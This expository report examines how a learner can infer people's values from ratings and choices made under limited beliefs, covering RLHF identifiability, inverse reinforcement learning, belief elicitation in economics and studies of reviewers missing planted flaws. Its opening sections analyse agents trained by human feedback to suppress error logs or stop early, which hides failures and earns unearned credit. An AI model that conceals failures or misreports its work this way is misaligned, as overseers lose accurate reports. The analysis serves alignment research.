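An evaluator who moderately suspects that the agent is hiding a failure can still reward it for doing so. A visible failure carries a certain penalty of 5, while a silent log carries an expected penalty of 6 times the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. Hiding errors therefore looks better whenever that probability is below five sixths, so even an evaluator who is 80% sure that the agent is hiding a failure would give feedback that rewards hiding it.

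Strong suspicion can cause a different problem. If installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure values stopping there at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors shown is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator also values it at −2.5 on average because the log shows whether it failed. The naive learner therefore favours trying the installation, even though it will probably fail.

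This is *overjustification*, where the agent makes the evaluator underestimate it less but gets worse results by the evaluator's own values. The second example shows it more directly. The agent has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The normal log records only errors, so it doesn't show a successful installation. A detailed log would, but the evaluator finds such logs a nuisance. In this example, success is worth 5, failure −1 and the nuisance −1 whenever the installation succeeds, and half the attempts succeed, as before. The table counts value from the point when Python is installed. The sceptical evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log means success, and the trusting one thinks there is a 90% chance.

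| What the agent does after installing Python | True value | Looks to the sceptic | Looks to the truster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs NumPy with the normal log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The sceptic's feedback leads the agent to write detailed logs that the sceptic doesn't want, while the truster's feedback leads it to stop early and get credit for work it never did.

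Lang and colleagues prove that these failures are the only ways for this kind of training to go wrong if each state always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because how good a policy looks equals its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. A policy that is worse than the truly best one but looks better must therefore have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate.

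A belief-aware learner can correct for the evaluator's guesses, but it may still have too little information to infer the evaluator's values. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, the learner can tell from the feedback only that their values average 10. Values of 0 for an ordinary success and 20 for a success with errors suppressed would fit the feedback equally well, and a learner that adopted them would teach the agent to suppress errors. The bundle of confidence and correctness causes the same problem, and the same formula for the ambiguity applies, because here too the evaluator always gives the two outcomes probabilities in a fixed proportion.

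The outcome is better in the NumPy example, where the ambiguity is zero even though the evaluator can't tell success from stopping by reading a silent log. In this model, the value of a trajectory is the sum of the values of its states. Lang and colleagues show that any change to the state values that changes the returns would also change some of the evaluator's choices.

Lang and colleagues tried both learners on two versions of each example, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. The naive learner missed the best policy in all four cases. The belief-aware learner found it in three, including both versions of the NumPy example. They attribute its one success in the CUDA example to luck, because the feedback didn't determine which policy was best. The environments are tiny and artificial, so the results illustrate the theory but don't show how often either failure would occur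 in real training.

### Outcomes the person has no concept for

The programmer who missed a security flaw knows what one is and could say how bad it would be. For some outcomes, the person lacks the concept needed to make that judgment. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's picture of the world.

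Wentworth begins by observing that people care about things they infer, such as trees or the happiness of others, rather than the raw data from their senses. He calls these things latent variables, meaning quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. People also want the real thing, not just the impression of it. For example, someone who wants a missing friend to be happy wants the friend to actually be happy, even if they will never find out.

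One of his examples resembles the code review. An AI system shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news of mass graves, but overlooks a genocide that the pictures don't show. The system may conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news. A naive learner that distinguished visible from hidden security flaws would make the same mistake, inferring a weight of −5 for visible flaws and 0 for hidden ones. A belief-aware learner could avoid this mistake by attributing the low rankings to the person's belief that people were being killed.

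His example of ghosts is harder. Suppose someone cares whether ghosts are happy. A belief-aware learner could infer the weight of this feature from how the person rates houses that they believe contain happy or unhappy ghosts. But the learner also needs the feature's actual value in every trajectory, and if there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what that number should measure. Setting it to zero everywhere would make the weight irrelevant, which might be right or might ignore something real that the person was trying to protect, such as respect for the dead.

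The person's concept of a ghost matches nothing in the world, while the premodern thinker has no concept that matches genetic engineering. Wentworth argues that a learner has a problem whichever model of the world it uses. It may make wrong predictions if it uses the person's model, but a better model may not include the things the person values.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had described a similar problem within a single agent. An ontology, in his sense, is an agent's model of what exists and how it behaves. An agent with a goal defined in one ontology faces an *ontological crisis* when it adopts another in which the goal may have no clear meaning. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model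 may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it needs some way to translate its goal.

De Blanc proposed a method of translation and tried it on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. A program searched for the match between positions in the two models that would let each model predict the other's behaviour most accurately, using probabilities where no exact match existed. The best match from ten runs paired the ends with the ends and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old ones. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

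This agrees with common sense, but the method would give an equally precise answer in cases where common sense doesn't provide one. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the new middle position would have received about half the value of the goal. The original goal doesn't determine whether standing there is half as good. De Blanc mentions a second reading even of the simple case, though he finds it less plausible. In that reading, the agent should stand one step from the end because the corridor is longer than expected. He calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

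It is therefore unclear whether people have values over outcomes they can't yet conceive of. They may, if the right weight is whatever the person would arrive at after learning about the outcome. De Blanc notes that people go through ontological crises too, and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values. If they do so in a regular way, a learner could in principle predict the result. But two equally fair explanations of a new technology might leave the same person with opposite opinions of it. There would then be several candidate weights and no fact about which is correct. The answer probably varies with the outcome. Wentworth points out that some concepts, such as that of a tree, refer to patterns that even a very different mind could recognise. A new outcome that shares such patterns with familiar ones seems more likely to have a definite value for the person.

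Lacking a concept is different from lacking opportunities to act on it. Wentworth observes that a person's choices can't reveal how much they care about strangers whom those choices never affect. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, similarly argues that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI system must predict the rest from a limited sample. In such cases the value may still be definite, because the person knows what it is for a stranger to be happy and could judge a hypothetical case about one.

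### Which comparisons remain possible

Feedback can still be useful when beliefs fall short. To choose between two trajectories, the learner needs only the difference between their values, which it can sometimes calculate even when it can't calculate either value.

The proof of the completeness theorem works for such differences too. If the difference between the feature strengths of two trajectories, ξ and ξ′, lies in the span of the evaluator's beliefs, it is a mixture of the beliefs about some observations o₁ to oₘ, with coefficients c₁ to cₘ. The same mixture of ratings then gives the difference in value:

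G(ξ) − G(ξ′) = c₁F(o₁) + … + cₘF(oₘ).

In the code review without block T, for instance, the learner can compare simple flawed code, (1, 0, 1, 1), with plain flawed code, (1, 0, 0, 1). Their difference is (0, 0, 1, 0), which is the programmer's belief about Q minus the belief about S, so the simple version is better by 4 − 3 = 1. The unknown weight affects both versions equally, so the learner knows which is better even though it doesn't know whether either is worth having.

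The learner can thus correctly rank all code with the same number of security flaws. If it has ruled out no weights, it can't rank code with different numbers of flaws, because some value of t puts the code with more flaws ahead and another puts it behind. The same applies to policies if we compare their average feature strengths. If two coding systems produce flaws at the same rate, the learner can tell which one the programmer should prefer.

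With the chatbot, the learner can compare answers only if they differ equally in confidence and correctness. It can tell that a confident correct answer is better than a hesitant wrong one, but it can't tell whether to correct a confident mistake, because that changes only correctness.

The harm a shortfall does therefore depends on the choices the system faces. If every version of a program must use the same flawed component, the weight of that flaw doesn't affect the choice among them, but it becomes crucial once the system can add or remove the flaw.

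### Why optimisation makes the gap worse

Training searches for the trajectories with the highest scores, and a trajectory can score highly either because it is good or because the learner overvalues it. If the learner gives a feature too much weight, the search favours trajectories with a lot of that feature.

Suppose a coding system can take up to ten shortcuts, each of which makes plain valid code simpler by one unit and adds one security flaw. The programmer gives each unit of simplicity a weight of 1 and each flaw a weight of −5, so every shortcut changes the true value by 1 − 5 = −4. A learner that gives flaws a weight of 0 counts every shortcut as an improvement of 1. A system that optimises the learner's score therefore takes all ten, which raises the score from 3 to 13 but lowers the true value from 3 to −37. The learner's error of 5 per flaw has grown to 50 across the ten flaws.

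A small average error on the rated examples does little to prevent bad choices. If one in 1,000 rated blocks contains a flaw, and the learner overvalues flawed blocks by 5 but values the rest correctly, its average error is only 0.005. But if a system trained on the learner's scores can choose between plain valid code and the simple flawed version, it will choose the flawed version every time and lose 4 points on each block. The average error was low because flaws were rare among the rated examples, and training makes them common.

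Regret is the true value lost by following an inferred return function instead of the best available policy. Lang and colleagues show that the ambiguity can allow arbitrarily high regret, even if the learner has an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs and unlimited feedback. They also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than naive learning does. This can happen in the code review, where the naive learner gives flaws a weight of 0 and so accepts them only if they bring some advantage, but a belief-aware learner that happened to pick t = 2 would add flaws for their own sake.

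An approximate measure tends to fail once somebody optimises for it, which is often called Goodhart's law. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up to Wentworth's post, uses this to argue that an approximate account of human values is almost never good enough, and must be quite close to the truth before it is safe to optimise. The examples here suggest that how close it must be depends on the kind of error. An error matters less if the system can't act on it, as when all the available code has the same flaw. An error that makes the learner too harsh on flaws mainly makes it reject some worthwhile shortcuts. Errors that make something harmful look attractive are the dangerous ones, because the system's search will find the harmful option.

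### What a cautious learner could do

Unlike a naive learner, a belief-aware learner can calculate which comparisons its feedback leaves open, even when it can't infer the missing weight. It can then avoid acting as if those comparisons were settled. Lang and colleagues suggest research on learners that act conservatively in this situation, or that find safe return functions among those that fit the feedback.

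One cautious rule is to judge each trajectory by the lowest value that any fitting return function gives it. In the code review, flawed code could have any value, however low, so the learner would choose plain valid code, whose value is certain to be 3. This choice is right, but the learner would make it without having inferred that flaws are bad, because it avoids everything whose value it can't determine. It would also avoid an improvement that the programmer never notices, such as code that handles a rare kind of input.

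The same rule does badly with the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot can't give a confident correct answer and has to choose among the other three kinds. A confident wrong answer is worth 5 − t and a hesitant correct one t, so either could be extremely bad for some value of t. A hesitant wrong answer is worth 0 whatever t is, so the cautious learner would prefer it to a hesitant correct answer. Nobody would want the learner to have this preference. To avoid it, the learner would have to rule out some weights in advance, for example by assuming that correctness is never bad.

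Another rule is to start from what the system already does and allow only changes whose effect on value the learner can calculate. A coding system that writes code without flaws could then make its code simpler, but couldn't introduce flaws to do so. This seems sensible if the starting point is good, but if the existing code has flaws, the rule also prevents the system from removing them, because the learner can't calculate the value of that change either.

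Both rules require the learner's belief model to include the feature the person overlooks. The learner can be careful about security flaws because its model includes them, even though the programmer never notices one. If the model leaves out a feature, the learner can't calculate that anything is undetermined, and may treat two trajectories as equally good when they differ in a way that would matter to the person. To be cautious, it then has to use a cruder rule, such as avoiding behaviour unlike anything people have judged before, which would also keep the system from doing many useful new things.

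## Inferring values from choices made under different beliefs

People show what they value through their choices as well as their ratings. When they take a job, pick a degree or buy insurance, they act on what they expect to happen. Economists have tried to infer values from such choices for decades. Computer scientists do the same in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Both need choices made under varied beliefs, for the same reason that a learner working from ratings needs varied beliefs.

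### A choice between two jobs

Suppose a worker often chooses between a contract at a new company and one at an established company. By the worker's own values, the new company is better by 2 in a boom, worse by 1 in a slump and worse by 6 if there are layoffs. The worker doesn't know which will happen, so they multiply each difference by its probability and add up the results to get the expected difference. Their choices are slightly erratic. The odds that they pick the new company are e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the expected difference.

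| Belief (boom, slump, layoffs) | Expected difference | How often the worker picks the new company |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 1.1 | 75% |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.2 | 55% |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | −0.5 | 38% |

An observer who knows the beliefs and the formula can calculate the expected differences from the percentages. If the unknown values are a, b and c, the first two beliefs give 0.7a + 0.3b = 1.1 and 0.4a + 0.6b = 0.2. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives a = 2, so b = −1. Neither equation contains c, so it could be any number, however many choices the worker makes while holding these two beliefs. The third belief adds the equation 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c = −0.5, which gives c = −6. The same spanning condition applies here, with outcomes in place of features.

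The missing value matters once layoffs become likely. If the worker's belief changes to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the expected difference is −2.9 and they pick the new company only about 5% of the time. An observer who had seen only the first two beliefs and set c to 0 would predict 52%.

With only three outcomes, three beliefs are enough, but the observer needs more when alternatives vary continuously, as bundles of goods do. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) considers someone who always prefers the larger of two numbers and chooses between pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of choices, some continuous preference fits all of them and still ranks 0 above 1. In many common settings, the estimate approaches the true preference if the options are spread widely enough and the observer assumes that the person prefers more to less.

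### Bets that fit several beliefs

The observer knew the worker's beliefs in advance. Economists have traditionally inferred beliefs from bets. If someone will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays out $100,000 after a loss, they seem to think the loss has a 10% chance of happening. This inference is correct only if an extra dollar is worth as much to them after the loss as without it. Economists call utility *state-dependent* when the value of money, or of anything else, depends on which outcome occurs.

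*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband has a paralysing illness and may recover within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference implies that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. If money is worth three times as much to her when he is well, it implies that she thinks he has only a 75% chance.

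Her values are hard to infer from her choices because the choices depend on the probability of each outcome multiplied by its value, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. The worker with belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and values (2, −1, −6) has products of 1, −0.3 and −1.2. So does a worker with belief (0.25, 0.15, 0.6) and values (4, −2, −2). The two would still choose alike if an observer raised or lowered the stakes in each outcome. Yet the first worker dreads layoffs and thinks they are unlikely, while the second expects layoffs but minds them no more than a slump.

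The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory derives probabilities from choices, discussed this problem in letters with the economist Robert Aumann. Tsakas recounts that Savage admitted the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Economists have mostly responded by assuming that utility is the same in every state.

One alternative is to have people choose under probabilities that the observer supplies. Tsakas lists work by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983) among such proposals. In his example, the woman might say that she would pay up to $25,000 for the same cover if her husband had an even chance of recovery. Someone who valued money equally in both cases would pay up to $50,000, so the observer can infer that money is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. The observer can then use this ratio and the $10,000 premium to work out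 that she actually believes he has a 75% chance of recovery. The supplied probability serves as a second belief, although she holds it only for the sake of argument. Tsakas considers such methods cumbersome because they depend on hypothetical choices.

### Changing what students expect

Economists can also ask people what they expect. Tsakas, citing Manski (2004), says economists have more recently recognized the practical importance of measuring beliefs. In *Determinants of College Major Choice*, Wiswall and Zafar (2015) combined such questions with an experiment that changed respondents' beliefs.

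Wiswall and Zafar first asked students what they expected to earn with each major, along with other outcomes of studying it. They also asked what the students believed about these outcomes in the general population, and how likely they thought they were to graduate in each major. Then they told the students the true population figures and observed how their beliefs changed. Each student thus reported at least two sets of beliefs, and the experiment caused the difference between them.

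A student who expects economics to pay well and plans to study it may want the money or may just like economics, and researchers who ask only once cannot tell which. Students who like a subject may also expect to do well in it, so researchers who compare different students could mistake some of the effect of enjoyment for an effect of pay.

An invented example shows how a change in beliefs helps. A student expects economics to pay $20,000 a year more than history and has a 50% chance of choosing each. After seeing the population figures, the student expects a gap of $10,000, and the chance of choosing economics falls to 45%. In the model used for the two jobs, this lowers the log odds of choosing economics by 0.2, so each $1,000 of extra pay adds 0.02 to the log odds. The original $20,000 gap added 0.4. Since the odds were even, a taste for history must have offset that exactly. With equal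 pay, the student would choose economics only about 40% of the time.

In *Determinants of College Major Choice*, Wiswall and Zafar found that students revised their beliefs logically. They found that expected earnings and perceived ability both significantly affected the choice of major, but that tastes, which varied from student to student, were the dominant factor.

Varying only one kind of belief also leaves different values combined. In that result, "taste" includes everything about a major that stays the same while beliefs about the measured characteristics change. A student might like history because of the reading or because of the other students, and news about salaries wouldn't show which. An experimenter would have to change what the student believes about the reading or the other students to find out. The method also assumes that the information changes expectations without changing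 tastes. This is plausible for a table of salaries, but less so for a persuasive account of life as a historian.

### Rewards now and rewards later

Choices are harder to interpret when they affect later choices. Suppose a worker can attend a training course each evening, and thinks that any one evening has a 30% chance of leading to a better job. Let d be the value of an evening at the course itself compared with staying at home, and V the value of the better job. If the worker attends 73% of the time, then d + 0.3V = 1. The worker might enjoy the course and not care about the better job (d = 1, V = 0), or might find the course tedious and want the job very much (d = −2, V = 10).

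Economists who study such sequences of choices generally face this ambiguity. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) analyse how much of a person's payoffs an economist can recover from their choices. The choices alone don't determine the payoffs, so the economist has to fix some quantities in advance, such as how heavily the person discounts the future and how much they value one of the options.

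Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what remains open in a standard model. An agent moves between states by taking actions. It receives a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of rewards for each step of delay. The agent takes every action with some probability, and takes better ones more often. Even if the observer knows all these probabilities, any assignment of a value v(s) to each state fits the behaviour, as long as the rewards are

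r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average v of the next state).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and λ measures how erratic the agent is. The value v(s) covers everything the agent expects to get from state s onwards. Behaviour doesn't determine v, so the observer can't separate what the agent gets now from what it expects to get later.

Cao and colleagues confirm the size of the gap by counting. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the observer has only n × (k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n unknowns. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, the observer has 300 facts about 400 rewards.

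### Watching an agent in several environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first set aside differences between reward functions that could never affect the agent's choices, such as a constant added to every reward or a change of units. The remaining ambiguity depends on the environment in which the observer watches the agent, and an experimenter can reduce it by changing that environment.

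For example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on a shortest route. Moving the walls can reveal that the agent also values y. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, so the observer can compare how much the agent values each square.

An experimenter who can set up any environment needs only a few. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament. They then have the agent choose between staying in another state and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. They adjust α until the agent is nearly indifferent, which gives the value of that state. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments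 grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 20 environments are enough. Only the odds of the gamble change in the second stage, much as only the worker's probabilities changed in the choice between jobs.

They also simulated a more realistic experimenter, who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best estimate from watching the agent in a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They report that choosing new mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible was an effective way to find the rewards.

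In the model that Cao and colleagues use, two environments can be enough. Suppose two agents have the same rewards but face different transition probabilities (the chances that an action leads to each next state), or discount the future differently. The formula for r(s, a) must give the same result for both agents, so for every state and action

[v₁(s) − γ₁ × (average next v₁)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ × (average next v₂)] = λ log(π₂/π₁).

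The right-hand side is known. The second environment adds n unknowns, because the second agent has its own expectations of the future, but there are n × k equations in total.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that is easy to compute. The observer can determine the rewards, apart from a constant, if and only if 2n − 1 of these equations are independent. The number of independent equations is the rank of the table of coefficients, and it corresponds to the number of independent beliefs in the spanning condition. For the 100-square grid, the observer needs 199 independent equations out of 400.

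They tried it on such a grid, where the agent sometimes slipped to a random neighbouring square. Two agents with slip probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 passed the test, and the simulation recovered the rewards apart from a constant. Two agents with the same slip probability but different discount factors also passed.

Observing an agent in two different environments can still fail to identify its rewards. *Reward shaping* changes rewards in a way that cancels out over time, for example by adding reward early and subtracting it later. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to explain this failure. If shaping the original rewards one way for the first environment and another way for the second produces the same new rewards, both the original and the new rewards fit everything the observer has seen.

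Rolland and colleagues prove that observing more agents, in whatever environments, can't reveal all their values if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything the agents do. An agent may love sunshine, but this preference never affects its choices because it can't change the weather. The gap is harmless while nobody can control the weather, but a system that could control it would need the missing values. In an experiment on a grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues watched four agents under different wind patterns and still couldn't fully determine the rewards, yet the rewards they inferred led to the best behaviour under a new wind pattern.

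### Beliefs in place of environments

Each of these results assumes that the agents know their environment. But an agent acts on the transition probabilities it believes, whether or not they are right, so the same equations apply if believed probabilities replace the actual ones. A person who holds different beliefs at different times can therefore take the place of two agents in different environments.

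Suppose the worker who attends the training course reads an article saying it rarely leads to a better post, and now puts the chance at 10% instead of 30%. Attendance drops from 73% to 27% of evenings, so d + 0.1V = −1. Subtracting this from d + 0.3V = 1 gives V = 10 and d = −2, so the worker finds the course tedious but badly wants the post. The calculation works even if the article is wrong.

The inference goes wrong if the observer assumes that the worker's beliefs match the facts. Suppose the real chance falls to 10%, but the worker hasn't heard and still attends 73% of the time. An observer who assumes the worker knows will write d + 0.1V = 1 and conclude that V = 0 and d = 1, meaning that the worker enjoys the course for its own sake and doesn't care about the post.

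Beliefs that are too similar also make the problem ill-conditioned, and Cao and colleagues note that good conditioning is often a key requirement in practice. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for their test when the observer knows the transition probabilities only approximately. With four actions and discount factors of 0.9, the estimated equations' distance from losing an independent equation must exceed about 2.5 times the error in the probabilities.

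### When the observer must infer the beliefs too

The worker's attendance was informative because the observer knew what the worker believed and how beliefs and values together led to choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without knowing either. They assume the observer knows exactly how a person would act in every situation. They use *planner* to mean whatever turns the person's rewards into actions, including any false beliefs and biases.

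They prove that every reward function then fits the behaviour, because at least one planner produces the observed actions whatever rewards it is given. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since the observer can extend the planner to cover the new behaviour.

The choice between jobs shows how this can happen even with a rational worker. Suppose the observer knows the expected differences, 1.1, 0.2 and −0.5, but not the worker's beliefs. The worker's values might be (2, −1, −6), as before. They might also be (−6, −1, 2), which would mean the worker likes the new company best when it is laying people off. The second set of values gives the same expected differences if the observer swaps the probabilities the worker assigns to a boom and to layoffs. Every further choice would also fit both sets of values, as long as the observer makes this swap each time.

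Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the rewards. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, for example that the person values nothing and just acts as they do, or that every action is its own reward. Reversing both the planner and the rewards also takes little extra code and leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the explanation that a person competently pursues certain goals is about as simple as the explanation that they have the opposite goals and consistently act against them. This argument is less conclusive than the proof. It depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, and they do not prove their claim that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones.

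They also describe a poker player, Alice, whose hand is so good that her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice stays in. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have those cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. These goals are opposites, and which one explains her choice depends on how she forms her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann note that, in practice, one could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. The observer would then know her belief, and could infer from her choice what she wanted.

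Asking people what they believe serves the same purpose, but the theorem still applies, because an answer is also behaviour and, for any rewards, some planner would produce it. To use the answer, the observer must assume that people usually mean what they say and choose accordingly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions* and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want. They hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will determine the rest.

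Tsakas shows that such an assumption can be modest. Suppose the paralysed man has an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo in a trial, and his wife doesn't know which he received. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he got. Bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, or only if he doesn't, therefore reveal her beliefs without distortion from the changing value of money.

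Suppose these bets show that she would think it 60% likely that he had the drug if he recovered, and 20% likely if he didn't. For her overall probability that he had the drug to be 50%, she must think he has a 75% chance of recovering, because 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Dividing this by the 0.5 chance of a placebo shows that she thinks he has a 60% chance of recovering without the drug. The observer only has to assume that she doesn't care about the treatment itself, so she may value money differently depending on whether he recovers.

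Assumptions and reported beliefs can also be combined. For the worker, assuming that nobody likes a company better for laying them off rules out the reversed values (−6, −1, 2), but not (4, −2, −2). Asking about the worker's beliefs would rule out (4, −2, −2) too, even if the answers were rather inaccurate. If the worker's third belief is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) but they report it as (0.55, 0.35, 0.1), the observer infers a value of −12.5 for layoffs instead of −6, but still correctly ranks layoffs as the worst of the three outcomes.

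## What studies show about the range of evaluators' beliefs

Nobody appears to have measured the span of real evaluators' feature beliefs or counted how many of those beliefs are independent. Doing so would require the detailed belief model that the theorem assumes, but people who collect feedback for training usually record only ratings or choices.

The evidence is indirect. Experimenters have planted errors in code and scientific papers and counted how many people noticed them. These counts are evidence about whether every kind of flaw affects someone's beliefs at some time. Psychologists have studied whether people judge one quality independently of another, and how many qualities they distinguish. More recently, researchers have watched people check the work of AI systems.

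### Two flaws in the same program

An average detection rate can hide an error that nobody finds, so experiments are most useful when they count detections of each error separately. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, did this for two security flaws. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. The participants didn't know at first that the study was about security, and each received one of two versions at random.

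One version of the program copies whatever a user types as an employee number straight into a database query, so an attacker could type text that changes what the query does. This attack, SQL injection, is a textbook example. The other version calculates the price of extra holiday from the number of days requested, but doesn't check that the number is positive. An employee who asks for minus ten days would receive money instead of paying it. Each version also contains an ordinary bug unrelated to security.

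| Error | Reviewers who had it in their code | Found it in the first review |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) |
| Unchecked number of days | 66 | 14 (21%) |
| Ordinary bug, alongside SQL injection | 80 | 39 (49%) |
| Ordinary bug, alongside unchecked days | 66 | 37 (56%) |

The two groups did about equally well on the ordinary bug, so a difference in care can't explain why so few people noticed the unchecked number. Braz and colleagues attribute the gap to familiarity. Reviewers can recognise SQL injection by its pattern, but they have to work out how somebody could profit from a negative number.

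A rate of 21% could be enough to meet the spanning condition. Fourteen people believed that the code had the second flaw, so a belief-aware learner could have used their ratings to infer how much they minded it. Such evidence is scarce and easily distorted when the rate is low.

However, the condition concerns a single evaluator's beliefs. The other 52 people didn't notice the unchecked number, so their feedback doesn't show whether they would mind it. If a learner assumed that everyone had the same values, it could pool their feedback and use the 14 people's reactions to infer the values of all 66. But Braz and colleagues found that people who thought about security while programming, or who often reviewed code, differed from others in how likely they were to find the flaws. If the people who notice security flaws are also the people who mind them most, the learner will overestimate how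 much everyone else minds them.

It also matters whether people miss a flaw by chance or would miss it every time. Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying which kind, and asked them to look again unless they thought they had already found it. Of the 80 people who had missed the flaw in their code the first time, 20 now found it. If the first misses had been pure chance, about 29 would have found it on a second look at the same rates, even without a warning. The comparison is rough, since some people may have skipped the second look because they wrongly thought they had already found the flaw. Still, it suggests that many of them missed it for a more lasting reason than a lapse of attention.

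Such experiments understate the range of people's beliefs in one respect. They count correct detections, but a belief-aware learner can use false alarms just as well. The people who find the most flaws may also raise false alarms fairly often. When 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist. Reviewers may also have suspicions they don't write down, which would affect a rating but not a count of comments.

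### Errors that may escape everyone

Experiments on scientific peer review have used more reviewers and more errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers, then sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

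The reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper identified it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't. Many reviewers' beliefs therefore included this error, but the averages don't show how many reviewers noticed each of the others. If half of all reviewers noticed the biased randomization in the first paper, then reviewers overall found an average of about 2.1 of its other eight errors. That average could mean that about a quarter of reviewers found each of the eight, or that about 42% found each of five and nobody found the remaining three.

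Only the first possibility would satisfy the spanning condition for a pooled group. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, especially errors concerning a study's context. This warning doesn't establish that there was any error every reviewer missed.

A short course seems to do little to help peer reviewers find errors. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers face-to-face training and others a self-taught package, with only slight effects on the errors they found. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve peer reviewers' ability to detect errors.

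Records of ordinary work cover more kinds of flaw than an experimenter could plant. Across 135,560 code review comments in OpenSSL and PHP, two large open-source projects, reviewers raised concerns about 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. This suggests that expert reviewers, as a group, can notice a wide range of flaws. The other five categories may be blind spots, or programmers may not have submitted code with those weaknesses.

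Some flaws lie where reviewers don't usually look. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, including reviews by AI models. After an AI reviewer reported an error in one paper's code, a scientist wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, and that if the finding was correct, the paper's core data were wrong. Another scientist made a similar remark about a different paper. These are individual opinions about what human reviewers do, not a count of what they missed. But if the scientists are right, reviewers miss such errors because of a shared habit, and adding more reviewers with the same habit would not catch them.

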